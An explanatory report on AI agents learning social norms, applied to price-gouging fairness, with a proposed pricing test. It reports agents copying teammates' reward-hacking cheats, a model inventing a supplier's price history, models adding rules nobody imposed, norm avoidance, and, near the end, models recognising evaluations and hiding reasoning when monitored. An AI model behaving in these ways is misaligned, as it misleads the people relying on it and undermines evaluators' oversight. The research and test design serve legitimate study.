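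The norm against price gouging is not silly in this sense, because a shop that follows it leaves each customer $5 better off. But the norm treats a price increase after a storm differently from one after a supplier raises its prices, and that distinction looks just as arbitrary to a system given only payoffs.

### Fifty hidden rules

NormGym, which Li and colleagues released in November 2026, puts an AI newcomer into a simulated café with six to ten agents in all. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The café also has one of 50 hidden rules, which fall into four families:

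- Access rules limit where anyone may go, for example by closing the left-hand door.
- Procedure rules limit how or when they may move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination rules fix the shape of the queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation rules share things out, for example by giving each shirt colour its own exit.

An agent is physically able to break the rule, but when it does, a red X appears on it for one turn where everyone can see it. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the rule either, so the newcomer can see another agent get a red X. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the rule, and it writes down its best guess at each step. Li and colleagues then freeze the final guess and test the newcomer in new episodes, in the same café and in an unfamiliar building. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the rule.

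The newcomer's reward at each step is

*R* = *R*<sub>task</sub> − 20ω

where ω is 1 if it has just broken the rule and 0 otherwise. Each of its two goals earns 10 points, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task. There are also small charges for each step and for collisions. This is the worker's sum *R* − *C* with *C* supplied from outside. The newcomer knows from its instructions that a violation is expensive, but it has to find out what counts as one.

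The table gives the percentage of café tests in which the newcomer finished its task without a single violation.

| Newcomer | All rules | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0 | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 |
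| Best person on each of 25 rules | 88.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 |

Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of its goals, so the errands themselves were easy. It also applied what it had learned fairly well in unfamiliar buildings, where its score fell only to 51.3 per cent. Four small open models scored between 0 and 3.3 per cent in the café.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the rule, so most of its failures came from not having learned it. The vending-machine models, by contrast, often knew the rule and broke it. This difference makes sense because NormGym punishes every violation immediately.

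The human figure counts only the best attempt at each rule. Fifty people tried two rules each, so each of the 25 rules got an average of four attempts. If every attempt had a 41 per cent chance of solving its rule, at least one of four would succeed 88 per cent of the time. The figure shows that people can solve these puzzles, but a typical person might do no better than Opus 5.

### Learning the hard way

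The models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then stalled, even though the models kept breaking rules. Li and colleagues found that the improvements came mostly from the models' own violations, less from violations by others, and hardly at all from watching others behave correctly.

In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol concluded that agents were not allowed to move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, it saw other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, but it dropped this theory only when it was penalised itself. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching and on their own mistakes.

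A new shop that learned the rule from its own customers' reactions would have to anger them first. Its owner can instead learn a good deal from the boycott of a competitor, and even more from seeing that no established shop in town raises its prices after a storm.

The newcomers also invented rules. In Opus 5's final guesses, 43 per cent of the separate rules had no basis in the true one. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas agents had to avoid. Extra caution does little harm in a café simulation, but a pricing system with the same habit might refuse to pass on a supplier's price increase because it once received complaints on a day when prices went up.

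Training helped only slightly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to choose permitted moves and to judge other agents' moves raised its score from 0 to 13.7 per cent, or about 7 of 51 tests. Part of that gain came from getting better at the errands. Even after training, the model almost never revised its guess in response to what others did. Larger models might gain more.

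The researchers also trained simple reinforcement learners from scratch, one for each rule, with a million steps of practice. These succeeded in 8.0 or 12.7 per cent of tests, depending on the design. Without the penalties for violations and collisions, one of the designs completed every task, so the penalties seem to have taught it mainly to avoid violations and collisions by leaving tasks unfinished.

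### Copying the neighbours' habits along with the rule

In an October 2026 study, Wynn and colleagues used a vaguer punishment. Three language models discuss difficult exam questions and revise their answers after reading one another's reasoning. Two already follow a hidden rule about wording, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If a message from the third model, the newcomer, breaks the rule, the others reply only "No response." The newcomer is a small model that does noticeably better when it can read the others' reasoning, so it loses useful help when they exclude it.

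Across 48 rules, a newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates hardly ever learned the rule, even when the researchers substituted a much stronger model. They then added a separate component, called a normative module, to rewrite each message before it was sent. One version edited the message to resemble the insiders' messages, and another compared messages that got a reply with messages that got no reply. The modules helped a great deal on average, though their success varied with the type of rule and the model that powered them.

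Another test gave the insiders personal habits that nobody enforced. One might write everything in lower case, while another used a lot of exclamation marks. The newcomers copied these habits along with the rule, and the better they followed the rule, the more they copied. In one community, the rule required only a particular symbol, but the newcomer described it as also requiring a triangle, the word "side" and the nonsense word "velmish". Modules that took sanctions into account copied the habits somewhat less.

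Copying is not always a mistake. Children often imitate pointless actions because they think that is how things are done, but Wynn and colleagues cite research in which preschoolers copied less when copying had a downside for them. To test whether models would also copy less, the researchers capped the newcomer's answers at 200 words and gave the insiders habits that used up many of those words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Most newcomers did not become more selective, and their accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell steeply, by more than half for the strongest model.

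NormGym seems to tell a happier story. When Li and colleagues gave all the background agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six rules out of eight. Several differences between the studies make this less of a contradiction than it looks:

- Li and colleagues used only rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved perfectly.
- They scored success, so a newcomer that copied a harmless habit could still get full marks. Wynn and colleagues counted the copying itself.
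- A red X marks one move by one agent. Silence follows a whole message, and any of its features could be to blame.

The last difference matters most for prices. Suppose a newcomer to the debate leaves out the symbol, the triangle and "velmish" and gets no reply, then includes all three and gets answers. Both results fit the theory that all three are compulsory, but the newcomer could find out only by leaving out one at a time and risking another silence. Similarly, if a shop responds to a boycott by restoring the old price, apologising and offering free delivery, and its customers return, it can't tell whether all three were necessary.

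### Programs that treat reactions as evidence

Researchers studied sanctions in much simpler learners before language models became agents. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2020) describes a foraging game in which some berries were poisonous, but the harm came later, so agents had trouble connecting the illness with the berry. They learned faster when other agents punished anyone who ate a poisonous berry. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped them further in the middle stages of learning, presumably because it gave them more practice at punishing and obeying. Similarly, a customer who complains about a shovel price on the spot gives the shop immediate feedback, whereas the loss of her business would take months to notice.

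Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, let the norms themselves emerge. Each agent used a public record of every punishment to train a classifier, a small network that predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour. The agent received a bonus for punishing in line with its predictions and a penalty for punishing against them. In one game, berries of any colour grew faster when most of the field was that colour. Half the agents preferred red and half green. Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often and ate better, but some settled on blue, which no agent preferred, because early accidents had become a norm that the agents then enforced.

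Two of their other results are relevant to shops. Agents that could see only nearby sanctions learned less well than agents with the full public record. The gains also disappeared unless the researchers stopped training the classifier after a time. They suspect that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifier sees no more examples of it and forgets that it was forbidden. A shop that has held its prices through ten winters likewise has no recent evidence of what would happen if it raised them.

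These learners needed enormous amounts of practice. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, cut it drastically by building in an assumption, that everyone else is pursuing their own interests within a shared set of rules. If an agent passes up an obvious gain, a rule may be the reason. The learner keeps a probability for each candidate rule and updates it with Bayes' theorem:

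P(rule | action) ∝ P(action | rule) × P(rule)

Suppose the hardware shop opens in a new town, and its software gives a 10 per cent chance that the town has a norm against raising prices after storms. With such a norm, a shop would hold its price 90 per cent of the time. Without one, it would do so only 20 per cent of the time, since it could earn more by charging more. The software sees a competitor hold its price after a storm. The new probability is

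(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.33

A second shop that does the same raises it to 69 per cent and a third to 91 per cent. Nobody has yet broken the norm or punished anyone, so this is the kind of evidence that the newcomers in NormGym failed to use.

If a fourth shop then charges more, the figure drops to 56 per cent. But if that shop's customers walk out, and walkouts are 12 times as likely where the norm exists, the figure rises back to 94 per cent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan left sanctions out of their experiments but note that a sanction would both show that a norm exists and give agents a reason to obey it.

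The AI learner watched three experienced agents who followed five rules, out of 68 that it considered possible. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods had needed millions. But in runs with five real rules, only about a third of the rules it had inferred with confidence by the end were real. One false rule was that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent dirty. The others cleaned the river regularly, so it never got that dirty and the learner never saw anyone move in those conditions.

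The shop could make the same mistake if its competitors held their prices only because nobody had got round to changing the labels. If shops without the norm would hold their prices 70 per cent of the time rather than 20, the same three observations raise the probability of a norm from 10 per cent to only 19. The inference depends on how well the learner understands what people would do if there were no norm.

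Learning the rule also depends on the list of candidates. The researchers wrote the grammar that generated the 68 rules. Even Kahneman and colleagues began with the wrong rule, so a programmer's list might not contain dual entitlement. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a language model could supply the candidates and their starting probabilities, which would combine information from the model's training text with the newcomer's observations.

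### Giving way at a crossing

*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a learner has the task reward but no such help. In the study, 96 people played a road-crossing game in pairs, one as a pedestrian and one as a driver. Each player started with 50 points and lost some by changing speed. Whoever crossed first won 50 more, and both players lost many points if they collided.

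From 3,456 of these encounters, the researchers extracted three principles of good crossings: the outcome becomes clear early, one player claims priority while the other yields, and the one with the better position or speed usually goes first. They then trained two reinforcement learners. One had a reward based on the game's score, and its estimated risk of collision stayed at around 0.15. The other had extra rewards for following the principles, and its risk fell to about 0.05. In matches against other programs, the score-driven learner did fairly well individually but noticeably worse on the two players' combined results.

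The comparison is imperfect because the second learner's reward also put twice as much weight on the risk of collision. People had extracted the norm from the data and written it into that reward, so the learner did not discover it. Programs trained to imitate the human players didn't learn the norm either. The one trained only on the best crossings did worse than those that saw more of the failures, apparently because it never learned to recover from a bad start.

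### When the neighbours cheat

In most of the examples so far, the others were worth learning from. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens when they aren't. AI agents wrote programs that had to pass a set of tests, including a faulty one that no honest program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. Agents could also open a file of their teammates' earlier work, which labeled each piece as accepted or not.

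OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. When the file contained a cheat labelled as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents without labels, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

Sanctions were a weak defence against cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents that then read the file cheated. Plain warnings worked better if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the file already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

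Models that ignore their neighbours in NormGym readily follow them here, which seems odd. One reason may be that, as Vaid points out, a teammate's cheat demonstrates a method that works where every honest attempt has failed. This would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats. The neighbours in NormGym, by contrast, demonstrate only restraint. Vaid's other explanation is that agents learned from the label what the system would tolerate, and gave that more weight than the written rule.

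Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so the tendency isn't inherent to language models. But the same model invented a price history for a supplier in Andon Labs' simulation, which shows that good conduct in one kind of work doesn't always carry over to another.

Both explanations apply to a pricing agent that can see its competitors' prices. If the shop across the road charges $20 after a storm and sells out, its sales figures effectively label that price as accepted. The agent can also learn from them that charging that price after a storm is profitable.

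### Reactions to prices

Li and colleagues acknowledge that real communities have noisier feedback, more varied behaviour and more changeable norms than their café. Customers' reactions to prices are worse feedback than a red X in almost every respect.

Others' reactions come late. Vinitsky and colleagues mention a diner leaving a one-star review several days after the meal. The models in NormGym could look back over only their last ten steps and a handful of older violations, but a shop may change hundreds of prices between a sale and the review.

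Customers' complaints are also noisy, whereas a single X in NormGym proves that somebody has broken the rule. Suppose 2 per cent of customers complain about a price rise they consider fair and 6 per cent about one they consider unfair. Fifty people buy a $20 shovel after the storm and three complain. Three complaints are about 3.8 times as likely if customers consider the price unfair, so software that started with even odds would now put the probability that they do at 79 per cent. But even if they do, about one storm in five would bring no more than one complaint.

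Complaint rates also depend on local customs about complaining. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls the informal rules about how to punish a breach "metanorms" and notes that they vary substantially between societies. Three complaints might signal outrage in one town and be routine in another, so the software has to learn how people object as well as what they object to.

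Customers also disagree about what is fair. The Chinese adults in Gao's survey split almost evenly over the price of umbrellas in the rain, whereas every X in NormGym follows from one fixed rule. A learner that assumes a rule exists will infer one even when none does, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did with the dirty river.

If the software learns which prices draw sanctions, it may learn to avoid the sanctions rather than the conduct. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking. An agent penalised for violations finds a way to keep the norm from applying, as a shop does when it withdraws a standing discount whenever it snows.

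A pricing system has one large advantage over the newcomers in these experiments, because the norm it needs is not silly and people have written about it at length. In the worked example, software trained on text about gouging might begin at 80 per cent rather than 10, and one competitor holding its price would raise that to 95. The higher starting figure would be a disadvantage in Tianjin, where the norm is weaker. There, evidence that one shop had charged more without trouble should lower the figure from 80 per cent to 33, provided the software takes into account what happens to other shops. In Toronto, the same evidence would be misleading if the shop's customers had not yet had time to react.

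## How to test whether a model has learned a price-fairness norm

A price by itself can't show whether a model has learned a fairness norm. Software that keeps shovels at $15 after a storm is following the local norm in Toronto. In China, where people split roughly evenly over higher umbrella prices in the rain, holding prices steady might only cost the shop money. The evidence so far comes from separate studies of opinions, behavior and hidden rules, and few of them involved prices.

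A researcher could combine the methods of these studies into a single test. They would measure what a community thinks of a price rise, check whether a model can predict this, and then put the model in charge of a shop where following the norm costs money. Nobody appears to have run this test, so the results in the worked examples are invented.

### Measuring the community's norm

The Canadian surveys asked people for their own opinions, but a norm depends on what people jointly accept. A customer can privately think $20 is reasonable and still know that the neighbours will be furious. Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, found a way to pay people for reporting the shared view.

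Each respondent reads about a situation and rates every action the person in it could take, on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Respondents earn money if their ratings match other people's, so they have a reason to give the rating they expect from everyone else. The payment rule doesn't favour any particular rating, and Krupka and Weber expect people to converge on the one their shared norm suggests. The four ratings count as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and their average is the action's score.

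For the hardware shop, respondents would rate every whole-dollar price from $15 to $25. One group would read about the storm and another about the supplier's price increase. Suppose 60 per cent of the first group rate $20 very inappropriate, 25 per cent somewhat inappropriate, 10 per cent somewhat appropriate and 5 per cent very appropriate. The price then scores −0.6.

Respondents need to rate the whole range of prices because a model may choose one in the middle. Krupka and Weber treat a norm as a rating of every possible action, and note that arriving five minutes late is worse at a funeral than at a bar with friends. If people rate $17 after a storm almost as badly as $20, a model that compromises on $17 has hardly complied. The Canadians' answers about the grocery chain barely changed with the size of the markup, which suggests that people might rate prices this way.

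Paying respondents to match each other's answers can hide disagreement in a divided community. If 55 per cent of a town objects to a price and everybody knows it, every respondent has an incentive to call the price inappropriate, and the results won't show that the other 45 per cent don't object. A separate group should therefore give their own opinions, with no payment for matching.

The researcher also has to decide whom to ask. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, a later paper with the same main title, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that people who would give money, people who would receive it and uninvolved people reported much the same norm for sharing it. Shopkeepers and customers may agree less about prices, so asking both would be safer.

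*When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) had people born inside and outside the United States rate tipping and punctuality, and varied whose ratings they had to match, such as those of someone from the same university or someone with a particular birthplace. Researchers could use the same technique to pay people in Toronto to predict ratings in Tianjin. Their accuracy would be a fairer standard for a model than perfect accuracy, since people may not know much about foreign norms either.

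### Whether people judge software by the same norm

Most surveys about prices describe a human seller or a firm. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) used Krupka and Weber's method to test whether people apply different norms to a language model acting for someone. Its two experiments had 2,658 participants in total.

In Britain, 1,153 people rated eleven ways one person could split £10 with another. Some read that the person had chosen the split, and others read that the person had let a language model choose. Both groups rated the equal split highest. But people rated eight of the eleven splits lower when the model had chosen them, and the difference was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones.

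The biggest fall was 0.21, on the scale from −1 to 1, for giving away £4. The rating for the equal split fell by almost as much, 0.20, even though an equal split isn't selfish. So people probably disapprove partly because a machine is making the decision at all.

In the United States, 1,505 people rated how appropriate it is to refuse an offered share of some money when refusing leaves both sides with nothing. They rated it more appropriate for a person to refuse a language model's offer than a human's, but the difference was clear only for offers of more than half the money, not for stingy ones. They showed no general objection to a language model refusing an offer on somebody's behalf.

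These games involve no prices, so they cannot show how people would react to software charging $20 for a shovel. The pricing survey could test this by telling two more groups that an AI system sets the shop's prices. If software's prices scored 0.2 lower than a shopkeeper's at every price in both situations, the gap between the storm and the supplier's increase would stay the same. If the drop were larger for the storm price, a model that had learned from complaints about human shopkeepers would underestimate customers' anger at its own prices.

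### Predicting reactions to unfamiliar cases

The next step is to ask the model what people think, using new minimal pairs, which are pairs of scenarios that differ in one detail. For example, a workshop that hires out its pottery kiln for $40 a day raises the price to $50. In one version, the only other kiln in town has broken. In the other, a day's firing now costs the workshop $10 more in electricity.

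Suppose 75 per cent of people call the first price rise unfair and 25 per cent call the second unfair. A model that has learned only to label price rises unfair might predict 60 per cent for both. The gap between its predictions is zero, so it has missed the detail that changed people's judgments, and its average error of 25 points may not reveal this. A model that predicted 85 and 35 per cent would be 10 points too high on both but would match the 50-point gap. The test should report both the error and the gap.

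Other pairs could vary details that affected answers in the surveys but do not follow from the simplest statement of dual entitlement. One pair could compare a surcharge with a withdrawn discount, and another could vary whether the extra money goes to charity. Testers should present each half of a pair in a fresh conversation, just as no Canadian respondent heard both halves.

The researcher should write the pairs after the model's training cutoff, keep them private and turn off web search, so that the model can't recite an answer. The famous shovel question can still help detect recitation. If a model is far more accurate about shovels than about kilns, it has probably memorized the survey rather than learned the norm behind it.

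The researcher can score the predictions as Strimling and colleagues did, by comparing the model's error with each person's. They asked the model about every scenario five times and averaged its answers, and they confirmed their result on the specific scenarios each person had rated. They needed only about 40 human ratings per scenario, but measuring a percentage requires more. With 150 people answering each half of a pair, the gap between the halves would still have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. People should estimate the percentage too, so that they and the model do the same task.

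The survey and the predictions should cover several communities. If the gaps in Canada and China differ, a model that predicts the same gap for both would be wrong about at least one, and its answers would suggest that it applies a single norm everywhere.

### From household robots to a shop

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is perhaps the closest existing test of whether models apply a norm without being reminded of it. It gives models 550 simulated everyday tasks, such as crossing a road or fetching an object. The model sees the scene from a robot's point of view and plans a series of actions. It can reach the goal considerately or inconsiderately, and the instructions don't mention the norm.

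GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro achieved the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Compliance rose when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and rose further when they stated the exact rule. So the models often failed to apply a norm they could follow when prompted.

A plain description of the relevant objects and people helped Gemini 3 Pro more than general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000 entries. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have more difficulty recognising the relevant details in a scene than with the norms themselves. A pricing agent could fail in the same way if it has learned the norms about price gouging but registers a storm only as a higher demand forecast.

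NormAct cannot show what a model would do for money, because using the crosswalk takes a robot only a few extra steps. Andon Labs' vending machine simulation does put money at stake, but its published results don't compare price rises that have different causes. A test of the pricing norm needs to do both.

### Two shocks with the same best price

In the proposed test, an agent runs the hardware shop for several simulated weeks. Its instructions are to maximise profit, with no mention of fairness. It orders stock and sets prices for dozens of goods, including shovels, which the shop has plenty of. A forecasting tool lists the expected sales and profit at each price, so a poor result can't be due to arithmetic errors.

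Then one of two shocks arrives. Either demand rises or the supplier charges more, and the researcher uses the figures from the earlier shovel calculation, which move the most profitable price from $15 to $20 in both cases. The agent's score is

*S* = price after the cost shock − price after the demand shock

A pure profit-maximiser charges $20 both times and scores $0. An agent that follows dual entitlement charges $20 after the supplier's increase but stays at $15 when demand rises, so it scores about $5.

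The reward for raising the price is also the same after both shocks. With these demand curves, a price *d* dollars away from the best one lowers profit by 4*d*² dollars, so staying at $15 loses $100 in either case. But raising the price to the best one takes profit from $800 to $900 after the demand shock and from zero to $100 after the cost shock. An agent might raise the price in the second case just to avoid a day without profit. The researcher can remove this difference by having the shop's other goods earn $800 more on the day of the cost shock.

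The table shows how several simple pricing rules would score.

| Pricing rule | After cost shock | After demand shock | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | $20 | $20 | $0 |
| Maximise profit within dual entitlement | $20 | $15 | $5 |
| Never change a price | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| Never raise a price by more than 10 per cent | $16.50 | $16.50 | $0 |
| Add every cost increase in full | $25 | $15 | $10 |

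Three very different rules score zero, so the researcher has to report both prices alongside the score. The last rule is also consistent with dual entitlement, but following it means selling no shovels.

An agent could score $5 just by holding its prices whenever it reads the word "storm". The researcher can check for this by pairing each shock, to costs or to demand, with both stormy and fine weather. In one version, a storm blocks a road and raises delivery costs. In another, the weather is fine but demand rises because the only competing shop has closed for repairs. An agent that has learned the norm should raise the price in the first version and hold it in the second.

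Before testing any model, the researcher should run a simple program that ignores the norm. Li and colleagues did this in NormGym, where a planner that had no information about the hidden rules completed every task but broke at least one rule each time. In the shop, a plain profit-maximiser should score exactly zero. If it doesn't, the two shocks are badly matched.

A model's prices will also vary from run to run. If they typically vary by $2 either way, 30 runs of each shock would be enough to estimate the score to within about $1. That precision can distinguish a score of $0 from one of $5, but it can't rank two models that score $4 and $4.50.

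### Raising the cost of compliance

A model that gives up $100 for fairness might not give up $10,000. Krupka and Weber describe this trade-off with the formula

*u* = *V*(π) + γ*N*

Here π is the money an action earns, *V* is the value a person puts on that money, *N* is the action's rating from the norm survey, and γ is how much the person cares about acting appropriately. In several versions of a money-sharing experiment, people were willing to give up roughly $5 to act appropriately rather than inappropriately.

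The researcher can estimate a model's γ by increasing the profit at stake. With ten times as many customers, the most profitable price is still $20, but holding the price at $15 costs $1,000 instead of $100. Suppose that after the storm $15 is rated 0.8 and $20 is rated −0.6, a difference of 1.4. If a model values each dollar equally, and it holds the price when $100 is at stake but raises it when $1,000 is at stake, its γ is between about $71 and $714 per rating point.

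This increases both the profit and the number of customers who pay the higher price. To separate the two, the researcher could keep the number of customers the same and say that the shop can pay its rent only with the extra $100. But people may excuse a shop that would otherwise close, so the survey would have to include that version too.

A model might also hold the price however much money is at stake. It would then resemble the firm opponents of kidney sales, whose views did not change with any benefit in the survey. This would still be weak evidence that the model acts on principle, because the money has no value to it. Testing people in the same simulated shop for real pay would show how much they give up to hold the price, although the comparison would never be exact.

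### Other reasons for holding the price

A model may score $5 for business reasons, keeping the storm price low because customers who remember a high one might buy less next month. The researcher can remove this motive with a scenario in which the shop closes for good tomorrow, all the customers are passing through, and nobody can post a review. If the score falls from $5 to $0, the model was keeping the price low to protect the shop's reputation.

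A model might also limit its price increases to avoid breaking the law, especially if it was trained on text about anti-gouging statutes. The researcher can tell the model that the law permits the shop to charge any price. This statement might also encourage the model to charge more in general, so it should appear with both shocks. If it raises both prices by the same amount, the score doesn't change.

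Some runs must remove both motives at once by combining one-time buyers with a legal price rise. A model that cares about both reputation and the law will hold the price as long as either applies, so it could pass a separate check for each motive without caring about fairness. People in the norm survey should also rate this combined version, in case they think the rule doesn't apply to a closing-down sale.

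The researcher also needs to check a low score. NormAct's three levels of guidance would work well for this. The model first gets no hint, then a reminder to consider how customers see the shop's prices, and finally the norm itself. In NormGym, telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule more than doubled its success. If a model still charges $20 after the storm when told the norm, the researcher can ask it which price the norm allows. A model that answers $15 can apply the norm but prioritizes profit when setting the price.

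The last control moves the shop to an invented town with a different norm. Customers there accept higher prices when demand rises but resent a shop that passes on its supplier's price increases. The model gets no description of this norm, only records of other shops' prices and their customers' complaints. If it learns the norm from these records, it should charge $15 after the cost shock and $20 after the demand shock, for a score of −$5. A model that applies the norm from its training text would still score $5.

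Partway through the test, the town's customers could start objecting to higher prices after storms. The researcher would then count how many storms pass before the model changes its prices. NormGym's fixed rules don't allow this measurement.

### Models that notice they are being tested

The greatest threat to the test is that the model recognises it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines leading models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

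*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, reports that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

Comparing the two shocks does not solve this problem. Suppose a model would charge $20 after both shocks in a real shop but treats the scenario as a likely ethics test. It predicts that people would condemn the $20 price after the storm but accept it after the other shock, so it keeps the old price only after the storm and scores the full $5. The score would then measure how well the model predicts the norm, which the minimal pairs have already tested.

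Suspicion that it is being tested can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. A false description of the test's purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

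In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" to a task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. This seems to conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's explanation, but it may fit, because the added line also hints at what the benchmark measures. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

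The shop test could have the same problem. A model may charge $20 if it infers that the test measures business skill, or stay at $15 if it infers that the test measures ethics. To check for this, the researcher could add a line to some trials that describes the shop as a test of commercial skill, and a line to others about how AI systems treat customers. If the score goes from $0 with the first line to $5 with the second, it depends mostly on what the model infers about the researcher's wishes.

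If the model mentions a test in 96 per cent of runs, discarding those runs would leave only 20 out of 500. The model might have suspected a test in those 20 as well, because models no longer need to write down everything they work out. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write less reasoning when they know they are being monitored.

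The score at least does not depend on the model's written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide, and a shop can't hide its prices from its customers. But the score doesn't show whether the model would set the same prices in a real shop.

Disguising the test better would help. A snow shovel after a storm is the best-known example in the field, so a temporary closure at a rival shop would be less obvious. The price change should also be one of hundreds of routine decisions. AISI has built a tool for this purpose that simulates realistic working conditions, based on an open-source testing program called Petri.

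The researcher can then measure how well the simulation passes for real use. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined how often models try to tell tests from real use and how well they can. For the shop, the researcher could give a model a mix of simulated and real trading records and ask it to guess which are which. If it guesses no better than chance, the researcher can place more trust in its test score.

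Records from real shops would be the best check. A retailer that already lets a model set its prices could compare the prices it set after surges in demand with those it set after suppliers' increases. The most profitable price is rarely the same after two real shocks, so the retailer would first have to estimate what a pure profit-maximiser would have charged each time. An error of a few dollars in that estimate could hide the norm's whole effect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar approach, which combines monitoring of models in use with fixed tests and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.
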